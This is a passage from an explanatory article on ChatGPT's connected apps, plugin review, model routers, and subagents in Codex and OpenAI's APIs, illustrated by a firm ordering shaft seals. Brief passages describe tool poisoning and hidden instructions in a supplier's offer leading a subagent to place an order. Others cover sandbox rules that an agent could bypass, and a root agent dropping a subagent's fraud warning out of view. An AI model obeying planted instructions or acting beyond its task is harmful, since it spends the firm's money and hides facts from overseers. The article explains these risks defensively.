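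ChatGPT has settings for this, such as one that lets it read freely but makes it ask before changing anything. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that these settings control how ChatGPT uses its access and do not reduce the access itself. If a fault in ChatGPT let an unapproved message through, Google would deliver it because the token is valid and permits sending, whereas it would refuse if the token were read-only.

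In a company, one administrator decides in ChatGPT which actions employees may use, and another decides in Google's settings which scopes ChatGPT may have. If the pump firm's Google administrator refuses `gmail.modify` to prevent sending, reading will probably stop working too. To block only sending, the firm would have to approve the scope and switch off the sending action in ChatGPT. For Microsoft's Outlook, by contrast, OpenAI lists separate permissions for reading, changing and sending mail.

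Companies can also let ChatGPT copy and index documents in advance so that it can search them faster. Blocking an app's live actions does not necessarily block answers from this index. If an administrator turns off live searches of a shared drive, for example, ChatGPT may still use its indexed copies of the same documents.

The employee has to disconnect the account to end ChatGPT's access, because changing a setting is not enough. Earlier chats and memories still keep what ChatGPT took from the mailbox until someone deletes them. OpenAI does not train its general models on data taken directly from Google apps, but it makes exceptions for data that users paste into a chat, conversations they submit as feedback, and data that appears in ChatGPT's response. On a personal account that allows training, the last exception could cover Alder's price as soon as ChatGPT quotes it. Business accounts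 are exempt from training by default.

### Services that change after review

To list a plugin in OpenAI's public directory, a developer has to verify their identity and prove that they control the server's domain. If the plugin connects to a server, OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* also asks for a demonstration video, five test cases in which the plugin should work, and three in which it should not act. OpenAI scans the tool descriptions automatically, and its review team tests the plugin.

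OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require descriptions to match what the tools do. Each operation must be a separate tool, so a developer cannot get one harmless-looking "run" function approved and use it to reach operations that nobody reviewed. Developers must also label whether each tool is read-only and whether it is potentially destructive, which includes placing an irreversible order. OpenAI uses these labels in its safeguards, so if Alder wrongly labelled an ordering tool as read-only, ChatGPT might treat a purchase like a search. OpenAI's automated review looks for such errors.

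The review covers the service as it was on the day, but the code remains on the developer's server, so the developer can change it later. OpenAI at first dealt with this by freezing the descriptions. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, jbrodriguez asked why a small change to a description had not appeared in ChatGPT and was told that any such change needed a new submission and review. A reply in another thread, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, confirmed that calls still went to the live server.

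OpenAI has since relaxed the rule. It now scans published servers daily, and changes go live without a new submission if they pass automated checks. If a check flags a change to an existing tool, ChatGPT keeps using the old description. New tools stay unavailable until OpenAI approves them. Developers can now fix a typo without a long wait, but most changes can also take effect without anyone reviewing them.

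Neither arrangement detects a change in what a tool does if its description stays the same. Suppose Alder's plugin has a tool described as "Returns the current price of a part", and Alder changes the code so that the price no longer includes freight. The description is still true, so a scan of the descriptions finds nothing wrong, but the assistant now compares Alder's price without freight to Birch's price with freight.

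Holding back changes can also break a service. If Alder renames the field `part_number` to `sku` and OpenAI holds back the update, ChatGPT will keep sending `part_number`, and Alder's new code may reject every call. OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep their servers compatible with the approved version until the new one is live.

Researchers have been finding security weaknesses in these links since the first plugins. In *LLM Platform Security* (2023), Umar Iqbal, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner described how users, plugins and the platform could each attack the others. They found plugins in OpenAI's store that showed the potential for such attacks, but not evidence of actual harm. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (2025), Mohammed Mehedi Hasan and colleagues studied the newer technology by running automated scanners on 1,899 open-source MCP servers. They found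 general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers and signs of tool poisoning, which means hostile instructions in a tool's description, in 5.5%. These servers had not necessarily gone through any store's review, so the figures don't show how common such faults are in OpenAI's directory. They are more relevant to a company that connects a server it found online.

### Overlapping services and data that travels

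ChatGPT uses installed plugins automatically when they seem relevant, so the model often has to choose between them. The guidelines forbid descriptions that tell the model to prefer one plugin over another or that disparage a competitor. They also require each tool's name to be unique, but only within its server.

Tools can therefore conflict even when their developers describe them honestly. For example, the pump firm's purchasing app might have a tool called `create_order`, which records an order for the accounts department and sends it to the supplier. Alder's plugin might also have a `create_order`, which fills a basket on Alder's website. Both descriptions are accurate, and both fit the request to order 400 seals. If the model picks Alder's tool, the firm may buy seals without its accounts department knowing. An employee who knows that there are two tools can avoid this by naming the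 purchasing plugin in the request.

Data can also move between services that are not directly connected. To place the order, the assistant has to put some information from the emails into its calls to other tools. But according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may also use information from an app when it writes web searches. After reading Birch's confidential offer, it could search for "shaft seal under $8.50", which would pass the price to a search service. Some apps and sources restrict such searches.

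ChatGPT may also save something it read in the mailbox as a memory and, weeks later, share it with a different app if it is relevant. An employee who asks a design app for a supplier presentation might not expect the app to receive Birch's price. OpenAI tells plugin developers to request only the data a task needs and forbids them to ask for the full conversation history. These rules limit what a service may request, but the model still determines what goes in each field.

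### Who answers when an outside part fails

OpenAI's contracts assign most of the responsibility to developers, users and business customers. Its developer terms make app developers responsible for the security and privacy of their services, and it holds the builder of a GPT responsible for the GPT's actions. Users agree to use apps at their own risk, under a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Another clause makes users "solely responsible for the actions you take using Apps". Business customers also accept each outside service's terms, and a company that publishes a custom MCP server to its staff must check for itself that the server is safe.

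Some plugins carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which means OpenAI has reviewed them for quality, reliability and usefulness. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* warns that the badge does not replace a company's own security review.

OpenAI generally forbids plugins to carry out investment trades, but it makes exceptions for certain providers, including the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The user has to confirm each trade in a form that the provider controls. If something goes wrong, the user has to contact Coinbase, because OpenAI's support staff cannot cancel or reverse the trade. Only the provider's record, not a message in ChatGPT, proves that a trade went through.

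For the seal order, this division is clear enough when one service is at fault. If Alder's server returns the wrong delivery time, the firm can complain to Alder. If the firm's own purchasing server places the order twice, the firm has to fix it. The case is harder when every service works correctly but the model misreads a result, for example by taking Birch's three weeks as three days. OpenAI's terms make the user responsible for the resulting order, even though the user may have had no practical way to spot the error.

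The EU AI Act assigns duties by role, and a contract alone cannot remove them. It distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model from the provider of an AI system built on it. When the pump firm uses ChatGPT, OpenAI has both roles, and the firm is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses the system in its work. If the firm builds its own assistant on OpenAI's models and puts it into service under its own name, it becomes the system's provider. Since August 2025, the Act has required model providers to give such firms documentation of what the model can and cannot do.

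A supplier of an ordinary stock database is neither kind of provider, but the Act's rules for high-risk systems also cover suppliers of parts. The system's provider and the supplier of a tool or component must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Suppliers who publish their tools under a free, open-source licence are exempt, which would cover many MCP servers. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules. They would not apply to an order for shaft seals anyway, because they cover listed uses such as ranking job applicants. If the seal order goes wrong, the firm has to rely on its contracts and on ordinary liability law.

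## Several models behind one product: pipelines and routers

A single ChatGPT conversation can involve several of OpenAI's own models as well as outside services. In a *pipeline*, every request passes through the same models in a fixed order, and each works on the previous one's output. A *router* instead sends each request to just one model, usually to save time or money.

### Speech and pictures in stages

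ChatGPT's first voice mode, released in September 2023, was a pipeline of three models. If the pump firm's employee asked aloud how many seals were left, a speech recognition model turned the recording into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. Each model could start only after the previous one finished, so the delays added up. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, it said the average delay had been 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. People in conversation usually answer within a fraction of a second.

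The pipeline also lost information, because only text passed between the stages. GPT-4 couldn't detect tone of voice, background noise or a second speaker, and it couldn't produce laughter or singing. Suppose the employee said "Order from Alder?" in a doubtful voice and the transcript read "Order from Alder." GPT-4 would have received an instruction instead of a question, and even a much better model could not have recovered the doubt from the transcript.

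GPT-4o did all three jobs in one network, which OpenAI trained on text, images and sound together. Engineers had previously divided this work between separate programs, but now training could improve all of it at once. GPT-4o responded to speech in 0.32 seconds on average.

The voice mode built on GPT-4o still needed a small extra model, a turn detector, to identify when the user had finished speaking. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that detecting this too early cut the user off, while detecting it too late made the reply feel slow. OpenAI's next voice system, GPT-Live, has no turn detector in the audio path because its voice model can listen and speak at the same time. But when a question needs deeper reasoning or a tool, the voice model passes it to a second, stronger model such as GPT-5.5 and keeps the conversation going in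 the meantime. To shorten the wait, OpenAI's server loads the conversation into the stronger model at the start of the call.

Agora, which sells software for live voice calls, compared GPT-Live with its predecessor. GPT-Live's median response was only 205 milliseconds faster, but its delays varied about a fifth as much. It treated one of 60 false interruptions as real, compared with 22 for its predecessor. Its new weakness is that it may join conversations not addressed to it.

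Another drawback of moving speech into the model is that the written record can differ from the speech the model received. The old pipeline already produced a transcript, which was exactly the text GPT-4 received. With GPT-Live, a server has to reconstruct separate messages from overlapping speech, because the chat window and parts of OpenAI's safety systems still require them.

Some developers still prefer the pipeline. How It Ships' *Agent in the middle* describes a team that considered GPT-Live but kept separate stages, because switching would have meant rebuilding its assistant's tools, memory and approval steps inside OpenAI's system. The team also wanted to send hard questions to a stronger model. ChatGPT's version of GPT-Live can do that, but only with the models OpenAI has connected to it.

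Image generation went through a similar change. From October 2023, GPT-4 turned a ChatGPT user's request into a detailed prompt, and a separate model, DALL-E 3, drew the picture. OpenAI had trained DALL-E 3 on long, descriptive captions, so expanding a short request usually improved the result. Revisions worked less well because GPT-4 could at first only write another prompt. If a user asked to move a pump to the left, DALL-E 3 might draw a different pump. In March 2025, GPT-4o began to produce images itself, using the conversation and earlier pictures as context. With ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI released in April 2026, paying users can have the system plan and refine an image before producing it.

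### GPT-5's router

Before August 2025, paying ChatGPT users chose from a menu of models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3. GPT-5 replaced the menu with a router that chose between a quick model and a slower reasoning model. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router considered the type of request, its complexity, whether it needed tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard". Once users reached their usage limits, the router sent their requests to smaller versions of the two models. OpenAI did not disclose how it built the router.

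At launch, OpenAI named three signals it used to keep training the router: when users switched models themselves, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. The first two are ambiguous. A user may leave the reasoning model because its answer was wrong or because it took a minute, and the router should learn something different from each case. OpenAI also normally saw only the answer from the model the router picked. If the quick model answered badly and the user gave up, the data didn't show whether the reasoning model would have done better.

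Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told users on Reddit that the router had been broken for part of its first day, which had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Many people were therefore judging GPT-5 by its weaker model. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was one model and that critics blamed the router for GPT-5's poor reception.

Users also objected to losing the older models, whose style some preferred. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, and VentureBeat reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI also added manual Fast and Thinking modes, though Altman still expected most people to want Auto, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

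In September 2025, OpenAI said the router would also send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Later that month, subscribers noticed that some of their messages to GPT-4o were getting replies from a different model. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would identify the active model if asked. OpenAI had good reason to give someone in a crisis the more careful model, but it could have labelled each affected reply, since an explanation on request only helps users who already suspect a switch.

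That December, OpenAI removed the router from its free and $5-a-month plans. WIRED's report, reposted as *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT's Model Router System for Most Users* (2025), says users on those plans then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in the series, unless they chose a reasoning model themselves. A summary of the story, *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), adds that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but had also reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, apparently because people disliked waiting.

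These figures show that far more free users got the expensive model with the router than when they had to choose it themselves, which counts against the common suspicion that the router existed to give people cheaper answers. The figures are also the best argument for automatic routing, because most people never open a model menu, even when their questions need more reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught users why a slower answer can be better.

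OpenAI also had a commercial reason to sort requests. In *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp*, Doug, Patel and colleagues (2025) argued that the router was the most important part of the release because OpenAI needed a way to earn money from more than 700 million free users. A router that can identify hard questions could also identify questions from people about to buy something. OpenAI could then spend more on those answers because it expects to earn more from them, without the users knowing why.

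### From a router back to a menu

OpenAI has since replaced most automatic routing with settings. In March 2026, it moved automatic switching for paying users into a configuration menu, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). In August, it began using one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both quick answers and deeper reasoning on the Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says that choosing more effort should no longer feel like switching to a model with a different style. OpenAI had announced the goal of using a single model when it launched GPT-5, and the change moved a second part of the system inside the model.

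ChatGPT stopped switching automatically for Plus and Pro users in September, and typing "think harder" has not changed the reasoning level since then. Companies on the Business plan can still let ChatGPT add reasoning automatically.

By December 2026, the choice depended on the product and the plan. In ordinary chats, paying users chose a level of reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that GPT-6.2 handled the levels from Instant to Extra High as it rolled out to each account. Plus stopped at High, while Pro and business plans included Extra High. Some plans had a further level called Pro, which still used the older GPT-6 Astra. In ChatGPT Work and Codex, users could select models by name, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra.

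Free users get a version of Luna, the smallest of these models, with a "Think" button for harder questions. The Decoder criticised OpenAI for restricting free users to its weakest model, though Luna was only slightly less accurate than Sol in OpenAI's test of financial, medical and legal questions. Answers containing a factual error were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol. The test does not cover long tasks with many tool calls, where the gap between Luna and Sol could be larger.

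Developers using OpenAI's programming interface name the model in each request, so those who want a router have to build or buy one. They also usually set the model's *reasoning effort*, which influences how much it reasons before it answers. The levels are none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, but not every model offers all six. GPT-6.1 Terra does, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always do some reasoning.

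### What a cheaper first attempt saves

Suppose that comparing the two seal offers requires 10,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, gives the prices for the two larger models, and Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, gives Luna's:

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the comparison |
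|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.16 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.04 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.002 |

A firm with many such tasks could use a *cascade*, which tries Sol first, checks the answer and passes the task to Astra if the check fails. If *s* is the cost of Sol, *a* the cost of Astra, *k* the cost of the check and *h* the share of tasks passed on, the average cost is

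*s* + *k* + *h* × *a*.

With a free check and a quarter of tasks passed on, this is 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.16 = $0.08, half the price of using Astra every time. A router chooses before either model starts, so it doesn't pay for failed attempts by Sol. If the router itself costs *r*, the average is

*r* + (1 − *h*) × *s* + *h* × *a*.

With a free and perfect router, this is 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.16 = $0.07. The one-cent difference is the cost of the wasted attempts, *h* × *s*.

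Checks and routers are rarely free. If Sol checks each of its own answers by rereading all 12,000 tokens and writing 100 more, each check costs 2.5 cents and the cascade's average cost rises to $0.105. Using Luna as the router would add only about a tenth of a cent for reading the request, but Luna would have to identify a hard task before any model had attempted it. For a cascade, a check in ordinary code is better where one exists, such as comparing the price in an order with the price in the offer.

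Even with a free check, a cascade saves money only if *h* is below 1 − *s*/*a*, which is 75% at these prices. These calculations also assume that both models use the same number of tokens. If Sol needed four times as many as Astra, it would lose its entire price advantage. In a coding test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, quoted by Willison, GPT-6 Astra cost about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol despite its higher price per token.

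Switching models partway through a conversation also adds cost, because OpenAI charges much less for input that a model has recently processed, and Sol can't reuse Astra's processing. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives a price of $0.40 per million tokens for Astra's cached input. With 50,000 tokens of cached conversation, another 2,000-token reply from Astra costs $0.10. Moving to Sol costs $0.12 for the first reply, because Sol has to process the whole conversation at full price, though later replies are cheaper. Developers can avoid this by changing one model's reasoning effort instead, which OpenAI now allows mid-conversation without losing the cached input. This is another reason to prefer one adjustable model to two separate ones.

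Researchers had tested both methods before GPT-5. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) used a cascade in which a small trained model scored the reliability of each answer. If the score was too low, the question went to the next model, which was usually more expensive. On three sets of questions, the cascade matched the accuracy of the best single model and cost 59% to 98% less. The largest saving came from classifying news headlines about the price of gold, a narrow task for which the researchers could train the scoring model on similar examples.

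*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) trained routers on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. On a set of conversational questions, one router kept 95% of GPT-4's performance while sending it only 26% of the questions. On the MMLU exam, routers trained only on these votes did little better than random assignment, but improved once the researchers added exam questions to the training data. A published saving may not hold for a firm's own tasks, so the firm has good reason to test a router on them first.

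The case for routing among today's models is strong. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, at about a fifth of the cost. Using Astra for all such work would waste money and computing capacity that harder tasks could use. Franzen argues for moving routine summaries and data extraction to Luna for the same reason.

### Hard requests that look easy

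A router's mistakes may barely affect the bill. Suppose 250 of the pump firm's 1,000 tasks need Astra, but the router mistakenly sends 50 of them to Sol and 75 easy tasks to Astra. The average cost per task rises only from $0.07 to $0.073, so a manager looking at the accounts would see little sign that 50 tasks had gone to a model that couldn't do them. A cascade can even become cheaper when its check fails, because every bad answer the check accepts saves a call to Astra.

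Some hard tasks look easy at first. A router might reasonably send "Which of these two offers makes more sense?" to Luna because it is a short question about two emails. The difficulty only appears when the stock database shows how soon the seals will run out. A system can reduce the risk of choosing the wrong model by letting the first model pass the task on after it has read the tool results.

The right choice also depends on how much a mistake would cost, which may not be clear from the request. Using Astra for one of these tasks costs 12 cents more than using Sol. If *b* is the value of a correct answer and *g* is how much Astra raises the chance of getting one, Astra is worth using when *b* × *g* is greater than $0.12. For an answer worth 50 cents, Astra would have to raise the chance by more than 24 percentage points. For one worth $500, anything over 0.024 points is enough, so the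 firm should use Astra to choose a supplier when a mistake could stop production. If OpenAI's router sends the same request to a cheaper model, OpenAI saves money, but the firm bears the loss if production stops.

### Which model answered?

ChatGPT can switch models without the user choosing to. On the $200 Pro plan, it automatically switches to GPT-5.6 at medium effort when the user reaches the weekly GPT-6 Pro limit. At the lower levels, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model" after a limit. OpenAI publishes these rules, but someone reading an old answer may not know whether it came before or after the switch.

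The name on the menu may not identify the model either. OpenAI tells business customers that the model behind Instant can change as newer ones arrive. The name `chat-latest` works similarly for developers. The AI Track's *OpenAI Makes GPT-5.5 Instant the Default ChatGPT Model* reports that OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant available under that name. An application that uses `chat-latest` can start behaving differently without any change to its own code.

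Even a specific name can refer to two models. When OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation in August 2026, it changed only the version in ordinary chats. ChatGPT Work and Codex kept the earlier version under the same name. According to OpenAI's release notes, free users moved to GPT-6 Luna in October, but its help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna for them in December.

OpenAI eventually retires even the models that users want to keep. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that some users who wanted to keep that model considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. OpenAI does at least announce a retirement in advance, so a firm can repeat its tests on the new model before the change.

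Test results have the same problem. When GPT-5 came out, developers who requested it through the programming interface got the reasoning model, whereas ChatGPT users got whichever model the router chose. A test through the interface could therefore measure the reasoning model's abilities, but not how often a ChatGPT user would get that model.

Other companies' systems also substitute models during tests. Artificial Analysis labels one result for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 "max with fallback", meaning another model could take over some requests. OpenAI noted that the results for Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, left out nine tasks that had involved a fallback model.

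How a test counts the tasks that a fallback model answers can change the score considerably. In a test of 100 tasks, for example, the main model might answer 91 and solve 70 of them, while a fallback model answers the other nine. Leaving those nine out gives the main model a score of 77%, and counting them as failures gives it 70%. If the fallback model solves all nine, the whole system scores 79%. A buyer needs the whole system's score, but anyone comparing main models needs to know that the fallback model answered nine of the tasks.

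## Handing work to subagents

A router gives a request to one model, which can then pass some or all of the work to other agents. OpenAI has offered three ways to do this since 2024. In a *handoff*, one agent passes the whole conversation to another, which then talks to the user. An *agent called as a tool* receives a question and returns an answer, while the agent that called it stays in charge of the conversation. A *root agent with subagents* creates several agents, writes a task for each and combines their results.

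### From Swarm to the Agents SDK

OpenAI published Swarm in October 2024 as an experimental, educational library for building systems of agents. An agent in Swarm was little more than a set of instructions and the functions it could call. A handoff was an ordinary function that returned another agent:

```python
def transfer_to_purchasing():
    return purchasing_agent
```

Suppose the pump firm's general assistant has this function and an employee asks it to order seals. The model outputs a call to `transfer_to_purchasing`. Swarm runs the function and, because it returns the purchasing agent, replaces the current instructions and functions with that agent's. The earlier messages stay in the context. Both agents may use the same model, so a handoff can change only the system message and tools partway through a conversation.

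This works well when a request clearly belongs to one specialist. But the general assistant takes no further part, so it can't check what the purchasing agent tells the employee. The purchasing agent also receives everything the employee said earlier, which might include a question about sick leave.

In March 2025, OpenAI replaced Swarm with the Agents SDK, a library meant for real products. It kept handoffs, let developers filter the history the new agent receives, and made it easy for one agent to use another as a tool. If the purchasing agent is a tool, it receives only the input the general assistant writes for it, and the general assistant can check the answer before replying.

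The choice also affects which safety checks run. The SDK lets developers attach checks, called guardrails, to an agent's input and output. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer. A check for confidential prices on the output of the firm's general assistant therefore won't run if the assistant hands off to the purchasing agent. It will run if the assistant uses the purchasing agent as a tool, because the assistant still writes the final answer.

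With both libraries, developers normally defined the agents in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* announced a visual canvas for arranging them into workflows. With the subagents of 2026, the model itself sets the number of agents and the task of each.

### Subagents in Codex

Codex had subagents by March 2026. Willison (2026) noted that month that other coding agents widely supported them too, including Anthropic's Claude Code.

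One reason to use subagents is to keep the main context short. A test run can print thousands of lines of which only one matters. OpenAI calls it *context pollution* when such output buries useful information, and *context rot* when performance declines as the context fills up. A subagent can read the whole test log in its own context and return the one line that matters.

In an example from OpenAI's *Subagents*, a user asks Codex for six agents to review a change to a program, each checking for something different, such as security problems, bugs or unreliable tests. Codex waits for all six and summarises their findings. Reviews suit this method because the agents only read. OpenAI advises more care when several agents write code at once, since their edits can conflict.

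Codex can also create one subagent for each row of a spreadsheet, which would let the pump firm check 200 supplier records in one job. Each subagent must report its result exactly once. If it stops without reporting, Codex marks the row as an error, so nobody mistakes a missing result for a clean record.

By default, Codex allows six open agent threads, and its subagents can't create more subagents. In the version that OpenAI documented in mid-2026, Codex created subagents only when the user explicitly asked. According to a newer OpenAI guide, a project's instructions or a skill can also trigger delegation. At Ultra, the highest setting, the model can delegate without being asked. A subagent uses its parent's model and reasoning effort unless someone chooses otherwise, so an expensive root agent creates equally expensive subagents. OpenAI's examples avoid this by using a small, fast model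 to explore a codebase and a stronger one for review.

Subagents also inherit the session's *sandbox*, the limits on which files and network connections an agent can use. A developer can set tighter limits for a particular kind of subagent. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that traces how a program works is read-only, so the sandbox blocks any edit it attempts. In another, an agent that reproduces faults in a browser has permission to change files. Its instructions include "Do not edit application code," but the sandbox won't block such an edit if the model attempts one anyway.

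Even a subagent's read-only setting can fail to apply. When Codex creates a subagent, it reapplies the permissions the user has chosen during the session, which override the defaults in the subagent's file. If the user has turned off the sandbox and approvals, they may therefore also be off for a reviewer configured as read-only.

When a subagent needs approval for an action, the request can appear while the user is looking at the main conversation. Codex labels it with the name of the subagent's thread, and the user can open that thread before deciding. If Codex is running where nobody can respond, the action fails and the parent agent receives the error.

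### One subagent for each offer

OpenAI has also built subagents into the Responses API, through which developers send requests to its models. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* introduced the feature in beta for GPT-5.6, and it now also works with GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers turn it on with one setting, and OpenAI's servers create and coordinate the agents.

For the seal order, the root agent could create one subagent for each supplier. Every agent has a name that shows its place in the tree:

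```text
/root
├── /root/alder_offer
└── /root/birch_offer
```

If `birch_offer` created a helper to read a technical drawing, the helper's name might be `/root/birch_offer/drawing`.

The agents coordinate through six actions, which OpenAI's servers carry out:

| Action | What it does | Example from the seal order |
|---|---|---|
| `spawn_agent` | Creates a subagent and gives it a first task | The root asks a new subagent to read Alder's offer |
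| `send_message` | Leaves a message for an agent without starting a new turn | The root tells `birch_offer`, which is still working, that the seals will last ten days |
| `followup_task` | Gives an existing subagent more work and starts or resumes its turn | The root asks `alder_offer` whether the price includes freight |
| `wait_agent` | Waits for an update in the caller's mailbox | The root waits for the subagents' findings |
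| `interrupt_agent` | Interrupts an agent's turn but keeps its context | The root stops `birch_offer` after it starts researching other suppliers |
| `list_agents` | Lists the agents, their status and their latest tasks | The root checks which subagent is still working |

The root agent begins with two `spawn_agent` calls, each containing a name and a task, such as "Find the price, delivery time and conditions in Alder's offer for part SS-40." Each subagent starts with its own context. It outputs a call to the firm's `read_offer` function, which the application runs as it would for a single agent.

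Meanwhile, the root agent checks the stock with `get_stock`. Each subagent gives its supplier's price and delivery time in its final answer. OpenAI's system sends these answers directly to the parent agent, in this case the root agent, which can then recommend Alder.

The root agent has not read either offer. If each offer is 15,000 tokens and each report is 200, the root agent's context grows by 400 tokens instead of 30,000. But as with the transcript in ChatGPT's old voice mode, anything left out of the report doesn't reach the root agent. Suppose Alder's offer has a minimum order of 500 seals and `alder_offer` doesn't mention it. The subagent would still have the offer in its context, so the root agent could ask about a minimum order, but it has no particular reason to.

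The current version of OpenAI's guide includes one way to catch such mistakes. In a sample program that compares two proposals, the root agent creates a subagent for each but also looks up one proposal itself. It then uses that result to check the comparison. This requires an extra tool call and covers only one of the proposals.

The root agent also chooses how much of the conversation to copy to each subagent. If it copies nothing, `birch_offer` may have no information about the firm's shortage of seals and may ignore a line about express delivery. If it copies a 30,000-token conversation to three subagents, they process another 90,000 tokens, which costs 18 cents at GPT-6.2 Sol's full input price. The copies also bring back some of the clutter that separate contexts are meant to avoid.

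By default, three subagents can be active at once besides the root agent. Subagents of subagents count towards this limit, which developers can raise as far as they like. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on the depth of the tree of agents or on the total number of subagents that a run creates. If an agent's context grows too long, OpenAI summarises it separately from the other agents' contexts.

A root agent can get stuck waiting for a subagent, a problem that a single agent doesn't have. With ordinary HTTP requests, the application returns function results only after the current response ends. If the root agent waits for `birch_offer` while `birch_offer` waits for the result of `read_offer`, the response can't end. In one of its current samples, OpenAI tells the root agent to finish its turn without waiting, so that the application can supply the results. The sample in the earlier guide had no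 such instruction. Developers can also use WebSocket, a connection that stays open and lets the application return each result as soon as it is ready.

OpenAI recommends subagents for work that divides into independent parts, such as comparing proposals or investigating several possible causes of a fault. It recommends a single agent when each step depends on the previous one or when several agents would change the same data. For the seal order, two subagents can read the offers in parallel, but the root agent should draft the order, get approval and submit it. Reading in parallel saves time and, depending on the task, may also improve the answer.

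### The same tools for every agent

In this mode, every agent in the tree can use all the tools in the developer's request. OpenAI adds instructions to each agent's context that describe the agents as "equally intelligent and capable" and as having the same tools. Developers can add to these instructions but can't edit or remove them.

This is convenient because the root agent doesn't have to work out which tools a task will need. But if the pump firm includes `create_order`, then `birch_offer` can place an order even though its only job is to read a document. It might do so because it misunderstood its task or because Birch's offer contained a hidden instruction.

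The firm can avoid this by splitting the work into two requests. The first has subagents but only the tools for reading offers and checking stock. The second has `create_order` but no subagents. Alternatively, since OpenAI labels each agent's output with its name, the application can reject any call to `create_order` that doesn't come from `/root`. The developer has to add this check, because OpenAI's sample code runs function calls from the root agent and subagents alike. The check protects only functions that the application runs itself. If a tool runs on OpenAI's servers, the application may see the call too late to stop it.

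The root agent decides what to tell the user. OpenAI's sample programs show the user only the root agent's text and write the subagents' text to a separate log, labeled by agent name. Developers have to build this separation into their own programs. A program that displayed everything might show the employee a recommendation from `birch_offer` based on price alone, before the root agent had taken the stock into account.

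The same arrangement can hide a useful warning. Suppose `birch_offer` reports that the bank details in Birch's offer differ from those in earlier invoices, but the root agent leaves this out of the final answer. The employee has no way to know about the warning, and the firm can find it later only if it kept the log.

The log also has gaps. OpenAI encrypts the messages that agents send each other in this mode, so the developer can see each message's sender and recipient but not its contents. The mode doesn't support summaries of the agents' reasoning either. If `birch_offer` looked up the wrong part, the firm might see the faulty tool call without being able to tell whether the root agent had given it the wrong part number. This is a serious drawback for any company that has to explain its purchasing decisions.

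Developers who build their own harness can read the messages between agents, but OpenAI warns that these may contain grammar or spacing errors. It offers a prompt telling the model that a person may read its messages and that it should put proper spaces between words and numbers. This should make a log easier to read, although a well-written message can still omit the reason for a decision.

On 10 September 2026, OpenAI released a public beta of the Agents API, which runs Codex's harness for developers and handles subagents somewhat differently. According to OpenAI's guide, these subagents can't use the developer's own functions. They do inherit connections to MCP servers and the credentials for them, so they could still place an order through such a server. They also share one set of files with the main agent. If both of the pump firm's subagents saved their findings as `offer.txt`, one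 could overwrite the other's file.

The three products therefore give developers different kinds of control:

| | Codex | Responses API | Agents API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default limit | 6 agent threads | 3 active subagents | 6 active subagents |
| What a subagent can use | The parent's sandbox, or tighter limits set for that subagent | All tools in the request | MCP tools and their credentials, web search and shared files, but not the developer's functions |
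| How to inspect its work | Open its thread | Log its text and tool calls; messages between agents are encrypted | Read its saved history |

For a task with real consequences, Codex's approach is in principle the safest of the three, because a developer can give a subagent fewer permissions than its parent has. The Agents API makes it easier to investigate failures. Its live stream doesn't contain a full transcript, but developers can look up each subagent's history afterwards and find out which agent ran a given command. OpenAI warns that a "wait" in the stream can finish before the subagent does, so a completed wait doesn't prove that the work is done.

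### Too little delegation or too much

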